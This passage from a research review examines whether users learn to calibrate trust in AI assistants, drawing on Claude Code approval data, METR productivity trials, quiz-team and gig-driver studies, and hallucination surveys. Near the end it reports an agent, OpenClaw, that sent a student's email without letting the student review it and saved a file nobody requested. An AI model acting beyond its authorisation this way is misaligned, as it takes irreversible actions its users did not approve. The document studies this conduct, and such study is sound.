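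| User | Turns that go wrong | Wrong turns interrupted | Sound turns interrupted | All turns interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 10% | 40% | 1% | 4.9% |
| Spots more errors | 10% | 80% | 1% | 8.9% |
| Sets harder tasks | 20% | 40% | 1% | 8.8% |
| Is less patient | 10% | 40% | 5.5% | 9.0% |

Users who interrupt an agent more often have learned where it fails only if they are spotting more errors. The interruption figures probably reflect a mixture of causes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by apparent cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks.

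The more experienced users may also have differed from the others in ways that had nothing to do with experience. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such keen users may have been more willing to delegate from the start, and some of those who kept running into errors may have given up.

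### Better calibration or less care

People may approve more of an agent's actions because they are better calibrated and check only the work it doesn't do well, or because they are less careful and have stopped checking at all. The overall approval rate can't distinguish the two, because most of an agent's actions are harmless. If ten actions in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of the 1,000 and someone who never reads the requests approves 100%.

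Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness. An experiment in the same article is more informative because it measured whether people could tell a dangerous command from a safe one. Partway through a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers saw a permission request for a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people, but it fits the idea that approving becomes a habit.

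The testers had none of their own work at risk, and Anthropic was using the result to argue for replacing manual approval with an automated check. Developers protecting their own code might be more careful, but real users' settings also suggest that many aren't very selective. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval request, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

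Users objected to plans much more often, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presented. It is easier to check a plan against what one wants than to check a single command among hundreds. Some of these rejections presumably reflect a change of mind rather than a mistake by the agent.

The February study also looked at agents that Anthropic's customers had built. People were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, but in 67% of the actions on complex ones. If complex tasks go wrong more often, calibrated trust would lead people to be more involved in them, although approving every step of a long task may not be practical.

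### Developers' impressions of their own speed

People can also be wrong about whether an assistant is helping them. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this with 16 experienced developers in early 2025 and reported the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers chose 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

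The table applies the average results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| What developers forecast | 76 |
| What they believed afterwards | 80 |
| What the trial measured | 119 |

The true slowdown could have been from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown contradicts what the developers believed. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

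The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, though the trial didn't test whether they rejected the right ones. Even someone who judged every suggestion correctly could underestimate the time spent on prompting, waiting, reviewing and repairing.

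The developers probably made this mistake because they did each task only once, either with AI or without it. They could see whether the code worked, but not how long the task would have taken the other way. This resembles the feedback gaps in the advice experiments, except that the missing information was the time saved rather than the right answer. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken ease for speed, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this contributed to the slowdown. They also found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

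The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both results are compatible with a slowdown of up to 9%. The real benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR considers the data only very weak evidence of the size of the gain.

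Weak evidence suggests that developers partly know where AI helps. In the blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers could therefore misjudge the average effect but still recognise which tasks benefit more. This estimate is also uncertain because developers withheld some tasks from the experiment.

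People's impressions have meanwhile become more enthusiastic. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes minor jobs quick enough to take on, such as building an interactive dashboard that a research project hardly needs.

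METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have corrected, or overcorrected, for the earlier finding that people overestimate AI's help, or their work may have been different. METR could inspect public work from two of the seven respondents who made the most extreme claims, and concluded that both were overstating the gain. METR (2026) also estimated from seven staff members' Claude Code sessions that tasks would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without the agent, but it treats this as an upper bound because people choose which tasks to give the agent.

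Impressions are a poor guide when users have to compare what happened with the assistant to what would have happened without it. To find out whether AI saves time, a developer would have to do roughly what METR did: choose the tasks first, toss a coin to decide whether to use AI on each one, and record how long each took.

### Quiz players who could mute an AI teammate

Experts seem to learn faster when every decision is scored. *AI, Take the Wheel* studied 23 experienced quiz players in tournaments with 16 AI agents, and measured the players' reliance on the AIs and the accuracy of their answers. On some questions, any player or AI could answer first, and a wrong answer ruled out the whole team. After one such question described a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to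 mute that AI, which stopped it from answering for the rest of the game.

Muting varied from 30% to 100% with the round's theme. Teams muted the AIs more on music and spatial reasoning, where they were weaker, and let them answer on literature and military history, where they were strong. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving the AIs active. Compared with the best possible timing, 73% of muting decisions came too late and 18% too early. Some delay is unavoidable, though, because a team has to see mistakes before it can react to them.

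On other questions, the team gave its own answer, saw suggestions from two AIs and then made a final choice. Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with an AI's right one, and gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one 1.7% of the time. The study therefore reports more underreliance than overreliance. But with 1,440 decisions in all, these rates amount to only about ten cases of overreliance and a few dozen of underreliance at most.

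The overreliance figure also leaves out the most common way teams accepted wrong answers. In about half of all decisions, teams had no answer of their own or weren't confident in it. They took an AI's answer in 96% of those decisions, and it was right only 73% of the time. These figures imply that teams accepted a wrong AI answer this way in roughly 13% of all decisions. Doing so was often sensible, because a team with no answer had little to lose. But if overreliance means accepting any wrong answer from an AI, it was more common than underreliance.

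The best evidence of learning comes from questions on which the two AIs disagreed. Teams picked the right AI answer in 27% of these cases at first and 75% by the end. The themes changed from round to round and teams could choose different AIs, so learning may not explain the whole improvement. Each session lasted only about two hours, too short to show whether teams would retain any knowledge they gained.

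Fast feedback and expertise probably both helped. Players soon knew whether an answer had earned points, and they could judge many of the AIs' suggestions for themselves. When a team revised its answer based on its own knowledge of the subject, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 52% when it relied on the AIs' stated confidence. The developers in METR's trial were also experts, but they got no comparable feedback on whether AI was saving them time or slowing them down. The tournament included no novices and every game was scored, so we can't tell from it how much either advantage mattered.

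Expertise also goes with better results in coding. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using Claude to rate how well each user understood the task. Novices' sessions ended with firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, while the figure for users with intermediate or greater expertise was 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

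This study measured users' success and did not look at trust. It defined expertise as knowledge of the task rather than experience with Claude, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert on an accounting script. Part of the link between expertise and success comes from how the study measured expertise, because correcting Claude's mistakes counted as a sign of it. Still, the link suggests that many hours with an assistant won't make up for not knowing the subject well enough to see when the assistant is wrong.

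### Gig drivers and a week of noisy feedback

Feedback in real work is often quick but unreliable. In *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 51 gig drivers used a tool that recommended when to work and estimated their earnings. They used it for seven days within a two-week period and answered a short survey after each day. The study measured trust and intended reliance, but not whether drivers could tell a good estimate from a bad one.

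Drivers trusted the tool more when their earnings seemed to match or exceed its estimate. In the researchers' statistical model, this difference was about 0.4 points out of five on the first day and had disappeared by about the fifth. Several drivers said in interviews that the first day or two had shaped their willingness to follow the tool for the rest of the study. Even at the same level of trust, drivers were about 21 percentage points more likely to plan to rely on the tool at least as much the next day when their earnings seemed to match or exceed the estimate.

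However, a day's earnings also depend on demand, tips and luck. The tool's estimates were averages from past data, and even an accurate average will be too high on some days and too low on others. Drivers reported that their earnings were about equal to the estimate 49% of the time, higher 23% and lower 28%, which is roughly what a fair estimate would produce. A driver who lost trust after one slow day may have been reacting to chance. A driver would have needed many weeks to notice a pattern, such as estimates that were always too high on Monday mornings.

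How the tool presented its estimates affected trust mainly at the start. Drivers who saw a range of possible earnings began with an average trust of 4.2 out of five, and those who saw a single figure began at 3.3. By the end the two groups were almost equal, at about 3.5 and 3.6. But only 33 of the 51 drivers completed all seven days, and the most disappointed may have left. The researchers also counted a missed survey as a fall in reliance, so some of the apparent change in reliance may be due to people dropping out.

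### What people say they do after invented answers

Language models sometimes invent plausible but false answers, known as hallucinations. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experiences with ChatGPT. Of those who used such systems, 68% said they had come across hallucinations. Asked how this had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small drop and 31% a large drop. Some of those reporting a large drop apparently lost their trust only when the survey showed them an example.

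Of the respondents, 38% said they always verified answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. These answers are self-reported, and some are doubtful, since a few people who said they checked everything also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues cite another survey in which fewer than one in three users verified AI output.

Observed behaviour looks less selective. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, only about a quarter of people visited websites for some of the six hard questions and not others. People may well be more selective in daily life, but the result is a reason to be cautious about the 51% figure.

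Even people who check selectively may not have learned where the assistant fails. A quarter of respondents said they checked more when a mistake would matter more, for example in a university essay. This is sensible, but people can do it without knowing how likely the assistant is to be wrong. Others checked answers that seemed strange, which would catch absurd mistakes but miss plausible ones. The survey didn't test whether respondents could recognise a hallucination, and 14% weren't sure whether they had ever seen one.

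### When the assistant acts instead of advising

Users can reject bad advice, but an agent's mistake may have consequences before they can judge it. Pochampally, An and Chen (*Assistant or Actor?*, 2026) had 20 computer science students carry out five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students rated each task from one to five.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
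|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Writing and sending an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stood out because the agent sent it without showing it to the student first. All 20 students mentioned this as a risk, although most thought the email was adequate. One had told the agent to send the message but still expected a chance to review it. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, which is regret over an action that people hadn't authorised, even if the agent did it well.

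The researchers had expected the assignment check to have the highest stakes, but students rated it much like the low-stakes tasks. The agent only told them which file to submit, so they could look at the file before doing anything. The email couldn't be undone, reached another person and had the lowest rating for success. The study can't show which of these differences lowered trust, and part of the drop may just reflect a weaker email.

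These ratings of trust and preference came from a single session of about 45 minutes, so they don't show whether students would have caught a bad email or learned when the agent writes one. They do suggest that, besides the error boundary, users of an agent have to learn the boundary between what it will do unasked and what it will leave to them. Users can't infer this second boundary from a record of correct work, even a perfect one. In the schedule task, the schedule was correct, but eight students were surprised that the agent had also saved a file they hadn't asked for.
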